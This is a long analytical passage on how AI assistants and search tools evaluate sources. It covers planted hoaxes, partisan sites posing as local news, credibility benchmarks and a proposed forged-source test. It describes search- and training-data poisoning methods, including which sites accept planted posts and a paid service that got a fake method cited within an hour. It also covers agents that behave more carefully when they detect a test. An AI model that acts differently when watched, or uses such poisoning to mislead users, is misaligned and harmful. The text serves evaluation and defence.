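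Human readers made the same mistake. According to NDTV, researchers at a medical institute in Mullana, India, cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal later retracted the paper. The preprint server has removed both preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* citation made the models treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, because a paper by unconnected authors looks like independent support, but she doesn't describe comparing the models' answers before and after the paper appeared.

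The quoted answers show that all three products could repeat claims about the disease, but not how often they did. The experiment had no second disease with more serious papers for comparison, so it can't show whether the jokes made the models less likely to repeat the claims. Some of the assistants may never have read the jokes. An assistant that saw only a title and a short extract in its search results would have missed the statement in the methods section that the study was invented.

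### Learned in training or found in search

An assistant can repeat a falsehood that its model learned in training or that it has just found in a search. Osmanovic Thunström was targeting training, so she chose open sites that she expected Common Crawl to copy. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007, and AI companies use its collection to train models.

The early answers probably came from search rather than training. A company usually needs months to gather text, train a model and release it, but these answers appeared within a few months of the first posts at most. They are evidence that assistants passed on what they found without checking it, but not much evidence about whether training on a handful of pages can teach a model a false fact.

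Answers from 2025, when ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania, are harder to interpret because newer models might have trained on the posts by then. Testing a model with its search tool switched off would show whether its answer came from training or from search. The word "bixonimania" doesn't hint at eyelids or blue light, so a model that described the right symptoms without searching must have learned them in training. A model whose training text ended in 2023 could get information about the disease only from search or from the user.

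Removing a page or publishing a rebuttal can change the search results quickly, but a falsehood learned in training stays in the model until the company retrains it. Until then, good search results may still keep the falsehood out of the answer.

### A made-up concept in ten search tools

A larger experiment in spring 2026 had better controls. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. Their articles attributed this figure to a white paper from the nonexistent Stellar Orbit Fluid Dynamics Institute. Before publishing, they asked ten AI search tools about the protocol and confirmed that none returned any substantive information, so any later answer that used the invented details could be traced to their articles.

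For comparison, they planted articles on two other topics, a fictional split keyboard and the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each topic had nine articles, one on each of nine publishing sites that the search tools already cited often, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. The researchers then asked every tool five questions on each topic daily for a week.

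| Topic | Invented detail | Tools that cited an article, out of ten | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 94.7% less bubble formation | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Split keyboard | 62.3% less wrist pressure | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | AI completes 91.3% of their tasks | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited an article on that topic, starting from the day each first did so. This makes citations of the articles about the keyboard and programmers look more common than they were. The tools gave 1,004 answers during the week. If each topic accounted for about a third of them, the tools cited an article in about 39% of all answers about the protocol, 9% about the keyboard and 5% about programmers.

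Eight tools cited the protocol, including all four from the English-language web. Grok cited an article in 94% of its answers after the first citation and repeated an invented detail in 53%. The corresponding figures were 45% and 6% for Google's AI search, and 35% and 10% for ChatGPT. Perplexity cited an article in 37% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. Among the Chinese tools, ByteDance's Doubao repeated the details most often, in 66% of its answers, while Qwen and DeepSeek never cited the protocol.

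None of these figures measures adoption directly, because an answer that linked to an article and warned that no other source mentioned the protocol would still count as citing it. Every article also contained at least three signals of authority, such as statistics or attributed quotations. Without a plainer version for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the fake institute helped.

#### Why the other topics did worse

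Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four English-language tools cited the concept but mostly did not cite the other topics. Of the four, only Perplexity cited an article about programmers, and none cited the keyboard.

The programmer articles probably failed because they had to compete with years of discussion. The failure of the keyboard articles is harder to explain, because the keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol. The most likely explanation is that the questions differed. The protocol questions began with a request for a definition, which only the planted articles could supply. The keyboard questions were about whether it suited a situation, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it, and a search tool can answer much of that from reviews of real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topic,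 the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together, so they can't identify a single cause.

A follow-up with ten more invented topics gives this explanation some support. The researchers published only three posts on each topic, on Sohu, YouTube and the Chinese programming site CSDN. The tools cited a post in 32.4% of all 2,100 answers and cited every topic except an aroma storage box at least once, so invented topics did not fail in general. But they cited posts about the three consumer products (the storage box, a smart door latch and a collectible toy) in only 15% of answers, compared with 40% for the other seven topics, which included a snack shop, a theme park and a photography project. This is the pattern one would expect if real products crowded out invented ones, though three products are too few to settle the matter.

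#### Where the page appears

The choice of site also mattered. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five real but little-visited travel destinations. They published one article from each pair on a site that the search tools cited often and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers sooner. On the less-cited sites, the researchers had to publish at least 20 posts before one appeared. In the worst case, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site drew no citations within a week.

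A new site with no reputation therefore has trouble getting into answers, which should hinder content farms. The experiment can't show whether the obstacle is the model's judgment or the search index, because a model can't cite a page that the search never returns. But a forger can avoid the obstacle by publishing on someone else's site. The researchers tried 22 publishing sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to registering and posting. The site Medium, for example, required only an email address. Song and colleagues' agents avoided Medium when choosing among papers, but this preference has little effect when no other site discusses the topic.

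People can also buy planted posts. For $14, a marketing company that sells visibility in AI answers published 13 posts about "PedoSAT", a fictitious imaging method made up by Liu and colleagues. All 13 were online within 28 minutes of payment, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its invented details. This test involved one purchase and one search tool, so it shows that such a service can work but not how reliably. The accounts that published the posts had previously promoted unrelated businesses, which a search company could notice.

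After 11 days, the researchers removed all their articles on the three original topics, but Doubao still cited the protocol on each of the next four days. Users who followed the link would have reached a page that no longer existed.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists who eat hot dogs competitively. He spent 20 minutes writing it and invented a "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" and some of his rivals, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, but Claude did not repeat it.

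Germain succeeded with a personal website, while Liu and colleagues failed with 40 posts on one. Liu and colleagues used travel destinations that were real places and that other people had written about, whereas nobody had written about journalists who eat hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that public search data showed no interest in that subject. Search engines may also have already discovered Germain's site, whereas they still have to find a new one.

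An assistant could not have found a page contradicting the man who ranked himself first as a prank, so comparing sources wouldn't have helped. It could still have noticed that the only evidence came from the person who benefited. He would have written the article whether or not he had won anything, so it should not change the reader's belief about whether he did. A good answer would name the page and add that nothing else confirms it.

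Assistants repeated the claim within a day, which means it reached them through search, although *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) treats the episode as a training problem.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Bixonimania and the hot-dog title were false, but a partisan site can mislead even if every fact on it is correct, because it hides who is speaking and why. Before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how assistants treat such sites and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the main figures.

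The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 political sites that resemble local news outlets, six leaning left and six leaning right. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such site, and only one answer in the audit identified a cited site as partisan. Thirteen answers (7.7%) named no source in their text other than a partisan site.

| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
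|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are all consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so a single answer moves a score by about four points. The gap between ChatGPT (17 answers) and Grok (7) is probably too large to be due to chance, but the order of the chatbots in between could easily change in a second audit.

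Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap may reflect publishing volume rather than a political preference in the models. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, and a site with more articles has more chances of matching a question.

Failing to tell readers who is behind a source matters more than citing it. A campaign's own page is a reasonable source for what a candidate promises if the reader knows whose page it is. In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media was behind a site called *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. Readers could not tell this from either title. On 7 August, seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, the *Juneau Independent*, a local outlet unconnected to *The Alaska Independent*,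 reported who ran both sites. An assistant that searched for the publisher's name as well as the candidate's could have found that report.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people conclude that chatbots don't label their sources. But the counts are simple enough for others to repeat. A bigger limitation is that NewsGuard built the questions around 12 sites it already knew about, so the 48.2% doesn't measure how often voters would meet these sites in ordinary use. The audit also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

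#### A second test by NPR

A month later, the American broadcaster NPR found a similar problem with other questions. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used a network of such sites as sources, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those NPR collected. NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites.

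When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, praised the detail of his published plan and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The site's stated subject is Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. Ten such sites each promoted one Democrat, and each of those candidates was also the sole subject of a second site that published opinion articles.

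Ordinary newspapers publish little detailed coverage of a House candidate's cost-of-living plan, so a site that covers nothing else has an advantage when somebody asks about it. Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that relevance to the question influenced models much more than references or an objective tone did, and the *Beacon* was extremely relevant. A look at its front page would have shown that it wasn't a real local newspaper, because a real one would also have covered McCann's opponent or other subjects, such as the weather.

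The difference between ChatGPT and Google suggests that an assistant can avoid these sites with current technology. It doesn't show whether Google's model was better at judging them or whether its search engine ranked them too low to reach the model.

In a June 2024 NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian-linked network of fake local news sites in a third of their answers (Sadeghi, 2024). NewsGuard later reported that models sometimes confused established publications with Russian sites that imitated them (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025).

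### False stories that other sources contradict

Assistants did better in July 2026, when NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the testers asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the one about the monastery.

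Unlike most audits, NPR's also compared the chatbots with search engines. It collected ordinary search results for the same questions and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots were less likely than the search engines to leave the story unchallenged, although they cited state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, since a page of links with one good result passes even if the user clicks on a bad one.

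The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the answers NPR counted as failures contained useful context and links.

These stories were about public events that reporters and fact-checkers had covered, whereas the Cactus Gravity Protocol existed only in its inventors' articles. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, described by NPR, supports the same explanation. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

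Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to correct a story than in answers that succeeded. Those sources may have misled Claude, but a scarcity of good pages about some stories could equally explain both the citations and the errors.

Impersonation still worked in some cases. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites and state media had circulated a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

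### Asking about the same hoaxes later

Assistants now have better information about the older hoaxes. NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström revealed her experiment. The fake disease now has a Wikipedia page. On 25 February 2026, an anonymous reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that described Germain's hot-dog article as "deliberately fake" and explained the experiment.

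Such answers are weak evidence that the models have become better judges. Before Germain's prank was revealed, a search for the hot-dog championship could return only his page. Afterwards it could return news stories about the prank, so even a model that believed whatever it read would probably get the right answer. The same objection applies when a company fixes the specific questions a journalist reported. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent it, but this doesn't show how it would handle the next false story.

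Comparing several products on the same hoax at the same time is more informative. The Decoder describes an older case involving "Kyloren syndrome", an invented condition from a parody scientific paper. Google's AI Overview presented it as a real disease, ChatGPT's search tool recognised the paper as satire, and Perplexity didn't cite it. All three could find the same parody, so the results must differ because of their search engines or models. A tester needs a new falsehood that nobody has yet exposed to find out whether a newer model has improved.

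## How source judgment is measured

A hoax such as bixonimania can show that an assistant repeats one falsehood, but not how well it separates good sources from bad ones in general. To measure that, researchers have asked models to rate news outlets, graded the pages that answers cite, and scored how models handle conflicting documents. These methods measure different things, and two of them produced nearly opposite rankings of similar products.

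### Asking models to rate outlets

The simplest test is to give a model the name of a site and ask how credible the site is. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later updated with newer models) did this for 7,523 news sites with nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model was given only the site's domain name and returned a number from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site.

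The researchers compared the answers with a list that combined six existing sets of ratings by human experts. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models, but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. If the models' errors had been independent, a correlation of 0.50 with the experts would have led to a correlation of about 0.25 between models. The models therefore often disagreed with the experts in the same ways, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text, and a second model's rating of a site adds little to the first one's.

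Larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Seven of the nine also favoured left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones, compared with the experts' ratings.

These ratings are stated preferences, which Schuster and colleagues found do not reliably predict a model's choices. The ratings also depend on what the model learned about a name in training, so a site like *Space Daily* keeps its old rating after it is sold.

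Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 outlets' homepages. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also flagged 33% of the reliable ones. If one site in ten were unreliable, a model with that false-alarm rate would be wrong about roughly three-quarters of the sites it flagged, even if it caught 97% of the unreliable ones. GPT-4o mini and Llama often listed "local news" among the homepage words that had led them to consider an outlet reliable, and disguised partisan sites try to look like local news. A later version of the study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), extended the comparison to six models and added human judgments from a controlled experiment.

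To find out whether a model can judge a site it has never heard of, the tester has to hide the site's name. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, did so with 25,141 articles from 300 sites. Llama 3.3 70B judged each article, using Google results to check its facts, and a simple classifier combined the judgments into a rating of the site. Recent articles counted for more:

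weight = 1 ÷ (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

Suppose a site publishes 100 sound articles a year for five years, and then a new owner publishes 100 false ones in the sixth. The false articles are 17% of the total but 41% of the weighted total, so the method detects the change much sooner. With these weights, the method matched the factual-accuracy rating of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a service that rates news sources, for 95% of the sites, compared with 90% without them. An earlier method that relied on the model's memory matched 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 sites that had appeared after the model's release.

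### Grading the pages that answers cite

A model that can rate sites on request may still choose poor ones for an answer. *SourceBench*, published in February 2026, therefore grades the sources themselves. It covers 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned for 100 queries, which ranged from shopping questions to disputed claims. Each page gets a grade from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the content (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality), and five concern the rest of the page (freshness, owner, author, the domain's reputation and layout). The content grades count for more:

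score = 100 × (1.5 × sum of the three content grades + sum of the other five) ÷ 47.5

GPT-5 scored highest, with 89.1, followed by Grok-4.1-Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8. Ordinary Google search, represented by its top five results, came seventh with 79.9.

The grader, a language model called Qwen-Plus, is given only the text of the page, and the published procedure does not include searching for the author elsewhere. A forger could therefore raise a page's score by adding a full biography with links.

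The researchers checked the grader against two graduate students on 45 pages. Its average error ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. They had used these pages to choose the examples in its instructions, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent bias toward one style of page would not. One of the researchers also works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

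A score for cited pages reflects the search tool as well as the model. When the researchers switched DeepSeek's non-reasoning model from the search tool Tavily to Gensee, its score rose by about six points, more than the difference between second and last place in the main ranking.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used harder topics in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local affairs. They ran 600 conversations with each assistant. The user wanted to check the claim in half of the conversations and believed it in the other half. The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's (MBFC) list and left out sites that had no rating. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to split each answer into statements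 and check whether the cited pages supported them.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated citations that led to credible sites | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Rated citations that led to unreliable sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Citations per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversations that cited a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
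| Statements with support in any cited page | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements with support in a credible cited page | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

Unreliable sites made up only about 2% of GPT-5's rated citations, but it cited so many pages that 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. When Qwen Chat cited an unreliable site, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer relied on such sites.

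Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, which made the test easier, and both OpenAI models cited a fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the assistants would handle a fake expert on a question that nobody has checked. GPT-5 also cited credible sites more often when it used its longer "thinking" mode (85.8% compared with 69.8%). But the system switched to that mode automatically, and in only 58 conversations, so the difference may be due to the questions.

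In this study, Perplexity had the highest share of credible citations and GPT-5 the lowest. On *SourceBench*, GPT-5 came first and Perplexity's Sonar Pro tenth. *SourceBench*'s extra criteria, such as layout, can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-5 also beat Sonar Pro on domain reputation, by 4.74 to 4.18. The two studies used different questions, product versions and definitions of a good source, so neither ranking is a general measure of which assistant judges sources best.

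The largest comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, December 2025), tested six AI search engines, Google and Bing with 55,936 queries. Most of the queries were trending search terms or questions related to them. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 links on a page of ordinary search results. The AI engines' shorter lists were no more credible. Bing had the highest credibility scores and Gemini the lowest, and four of the six AI engines scored between Bing and Google.

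These scores also came from MBFC, which covered only 9% to 29% of the cited domains, depending on the engine. Wikipedia scored −0.9 on the study's scale from −10 to 10. It accounted for 32% of rated citations overall and 41% of Gemini's. Bing did well partly because 28% of its rated results led to bing.com, which scored 6.3. The averages therefore depend heavily on one rating of Wikipedia and on Bing's links to itself. The audit found no sign that AI search picks more credible sources, but its scores are too crude to show that the two kinds of search are equally good.

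### Pages read and pages cited

These three studies graded only the sources that users could see. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources shown to users with the pages the models had visited. It analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, all from LMArena, a site where users compare models.

| Model family | Sites visited, median | Sites cited, median | Answers with no citation |
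|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

A provider's own logs may not include everything a model read. In OpenAI's logs, GPT-4o appears to cite every page it reads, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that the logs leave out pages it read and didn't cite. In support of this, 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in the logs.

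Publishers see an uncited page as a missing credit, but leaving a page uncited may be good source judgment. Suppose an agent reads the three cinnamon pages and cites only the health agency. Its list of citations doesn't show whether the agent rejected Dr. Marwick's article or used her 27% figure and put the agency's link beside it.

Checking each statement against the cited passage would catch the second agent, because the agency's page doesn't contain the 27% figure. It wouldn't catch an agent that quoted Dr. Marwick accurately and linked to her article. A full check has to trace the claim to its citation, the citation to a passage, and the passage to a source whose reliability the tester knows. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), no current benchmark does all of this. Vykopal and colleagues come close, but they judge a source's reliability only by the site's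 general rating.

### Scoring how answers handle disagreement

A different approach asks whether an answer acknowledges that its documents disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, break an answer into single claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One version of their score is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The other is an average over all the claims of

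contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, which rewards answers that mention both sides. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly identified whether documents conflicted in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote reports from conflicting pages, about 51% of its claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and detailed instructions to hedge lowered this only to 50%.

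The score gives every document equal weight, so anyone who publishes more documents can change it. Suppose an agent finds the health agency's page on cinnamon and either one or four content-farm pages that repeat the 27% claim. If each answer below counts as a single claim, the second version of the score gives these results.

| Answer | One content-farm page | Four content-farm pages |
|---|---|---|
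| "Trials of cinnamon have had mixed results" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "Cinnamon lowers blood sugar by 27%" | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "Trials have been mixed, but endocrinologists report a 27% drop" | 0 | 0 |

The farm's owner makes the accurate answer look worse and the false one look better by adding three pages. The third answer, which presents an invented doctor as one side of a medical debate, gets the best score. Training a model to lower this score could therefore make it more vulnerable to synthetic consensus.

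Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and one of their cases illustrates it. A model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When told that its documents conflicted, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing gum was illegal. They also ran a small trial in which a model first judged each document's trustworthiness, but this raised accuracy on a set of common misconceptions only from 85.03% to 85.19%. The score is more useful for questions on which comparably reliable sources disagree, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design.

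### A sound test for long research tasks

A better test needs sources whose reliability the tester knows without consulting a rating list. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) simulates a web in which every site has a set credibility score. The paper leaves out sites with middling scores because models had trouble telling them apart from the others. This makes the results cleaner but removes cases that agents meet on the real web. Models may also reject too many of these middling sources. In the study by Loru and colleagues, GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the outlets with medium credibility as unreliable.

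The test must also record what the agent does. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents in misleading environments, found that agents didn't consistently check the underlying records when a page offered an attractive direct answer. Someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether an agent skipped that check or misread its result.

Researchers could meet both needs with a closed copy of part of the web that includes the places where a careful reader would check a source, such as a medical register, hospital staff pages and ownership records. They would invent all the doctors and enter half of them in the register. Each article would have a sound and a forged version with identical text, differing only in whether the register lists the author. Registered doctors would report real results, and the others would make theirs up. The articles would be about an invented compound,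 so the agent couldn't rely on its training.

An agent that never looks up the author can't tell the two versions apart, so it should adopt their claims equally often, apart from chance. A difference too large to be chance would mean that looking up the author had changed the agent's answers. The same design can test other signals, one at a time.

| Signal on the page | Sound version | Forged version | Check to look for in the log |
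|---|---|---|---|
| Medical title | The register lists the author | The register has no such doctor | A search of the register |
| Citation | The paper exists and gives the figure | No such paper exists | An attempt to open the paper |
| Name of a local newspaper | An independent publisher owns the site | A campaign group owns it | A search for the owner |
| Agreement of three sites | Three owners, separate reporting | One owner | A comparison of the owners |

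Some tasks should contain only reliable pages, including obscure ones like the regional pharmacist's, to catch agents that distrust everything unfamiliar. Each task also needs a run without the page being tested, to show what the agent would have answered anyway. The page's position in the results should also vary.

The researchers should run the search tool themselves so that they can record every query, every page and the text that reached the model. They could then tell whether the agent never looked for the author, looked but didn't find the register, found the entry but ignored it, or found it and acted on it. An agent that never looks needs different training from one that ignores what it finds.

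The main results would be two error rates:

wrongly trusting = forged claims adopted ÷ forged claims read

wrongly rejecting = sound claims not adopted ÷ sound claims read

The first is similar to SearchGEO's attack success rate. When the answer is a number, Pradhan and Goley's Source Preference Index can also measure partial movement toward a source. Refusals need to be counted separately, because an agent that gives up hasn't judged either source.

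*GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation errors, shows why both rates matter. It asked 13 models with online search enabled to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, would have had a perfect score on a test with only invalid references, because it caught all 50, but it also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

### Two agents with the same attack success rate

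Suppose an agent adopts 80 of 100 forged claims and 80 of 100 sound ones. Two developers each change the agent in a different way and rerun the test.

| | Original agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged claims adopted, out of 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Sound claims adopted, out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| Wrongly trusting | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly rejecting | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Cases in which the agent looked up the author | 0% | 75% | 0% |

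Both new agents have an attack success rate of 20%, so a test with only forged pages would rank them equal. But agent A has learned to discount pages selectively, while agent B has learned to distrust all of them.

The logs show that agent A reached its result by looking up who wrote 75 forged articles and rejecting them all. It adopted 20 of the other 25, or 80%, the same rate as the original agent. Agent B never looked anyone up, and its two sets of articles had identical text, so the difference between its results, 20 and 25, must be chance.

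When agent A adopts a claim, the odds that the source is sound rise by a factor of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. For agent B, the factor is at most 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25. If 10 of every 100 web pages were forged, agent A would make about 20 errors per 100 pages, adopting 2 forged claims and rejecting 18 sound ones. Agent B would make about 70 errors.

A hundred cases of each kind are enough to reveal a gap this large. Distinguishing a 20% error rate from a 30% one would take about 290 independent cases per agent, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Running the same case several times gives a steadier result for that case but doesn't increase the number of independent cases.

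### Biased judges and incomplete lists

Grading long reports by hand is slow, so most of these tests use a language model as the judge. The signals that mislead an agent can also mislead a judge, as when fabricated citations sometimes misled Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The models in Yang and Menczer's audit agreed closely with one another, which suggests that using a judge from another company may not correct this.

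Judges can also be inconsistent across languages. In one study covered by the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), models judged the same content in different languages, and their verdicts had an average agreement of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also found several judges that nobody had compared with human graders.

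The judge has an easier job in the test described above because the test's designers already know which pages are forged. It only has to decide whether the report states, for example, that the compound lowers blood sugar. People should still check some of the judge's decisions in every condition, because if it misclassified cautious wording as rejection, agents would look too sceptical of sound sources and safer than they are with forged ones.

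Lists such as MBFC's and NewsGuard's are convenient because they cover thousands of outlets. The six sets of ratings used in Yang and Menczer's comparison largely agreed, so the choice of list may not matter much for well-known outlets. But *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models recognise news brands, describes MBFC's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats them as one professional standard, not as the truth. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compare models' ratings of 47 outlets with those of experts and with surveys of different political camps. This can show whose opinions a model shares, though a popular outlet isn't necessarily accurate.

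Sites that no list covers are a bigger problem. If an answer cites two sites that MBFC rates as credible and eight that it doesn't rate, Vykopal and colleagues' method gives the answer a credibility rate of 100%, even if all eight are content farms. New farms and small honest publishers are probably the least likely to have ratings, and a model's own judgment matters most for these sites. A developer could also get an excellent score by blocking every site that the test's list rates badly, without changing the model's judgment.

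### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that detects signs that it is being tested may check sources more carefully than it would for a user, which would make its judgment look better than it is. Simulations can contain such signs. In the main runs of *The Synthetic Web*, 43% of the sites had low credibility, a far higher share than most searches return. A medical register with only 40 names would also be unusual.

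Testers can make an agent less likely to suspect a test by placing a forged page in perhaps one task in 20, among ordinary tasks and copies of real pages. They can also compare runs in which the agent's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may suspect a test without saying so in writing. Varying how artificial the setting looks is a more direct check. If the agent looks up 75% of authors in an obvious simulation and 30% in a realistic one, the 30% figure is a better guide to how it will behave for users. Even that may be too high, so testers also need some trials on the live web, using harmless inventions like the Cactus Gravity Protocol. An agent has less reason to suspect a test there, but its steps are harder to record.

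## What improves source judgment, and what it costs

The easiest way to change how an agent treats sources is to rewrite its instructions. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of how it built Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent divides a question among several others. Human testers noticed that early versions "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms", pages tuned to rank high in search results, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic says that adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts helped resolve the problem.

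Anthropic gave no rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the rules helped or whether the agents also began to reject good pages. The better sources included personal blogs, so a rule that favoured institutions would have discarded some of what Anthropic wanted to keep. Automatic scoring may also have missed the problem. According to Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of the same account, Anthropic had a language model score the agents' output on five criteria, including source quality. The summary still gives content farms as an example of what people catch and automation misses.

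### Asking for more scrutiny

Pradhan and Goley measured how such instructions affect trust in good sources. They repeated their workplace experiment, in which an analyst disagrees with three colleagues, under three system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The first prompt, which told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, had no meaningful effect. The second told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The third listed the exact flaws to look for, such as confidence intervals that were too narrow. A real developer wouldn't know the flaws in advance, so the third prompt tests roughly the most a prompt could achieve.

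The table shows the analyst's influence on the Source Preference Index, from 0 (the consensus) to 1 (the analyst's figure).

| Model | Impossible statistics, no extra prompt | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no extra prompt | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
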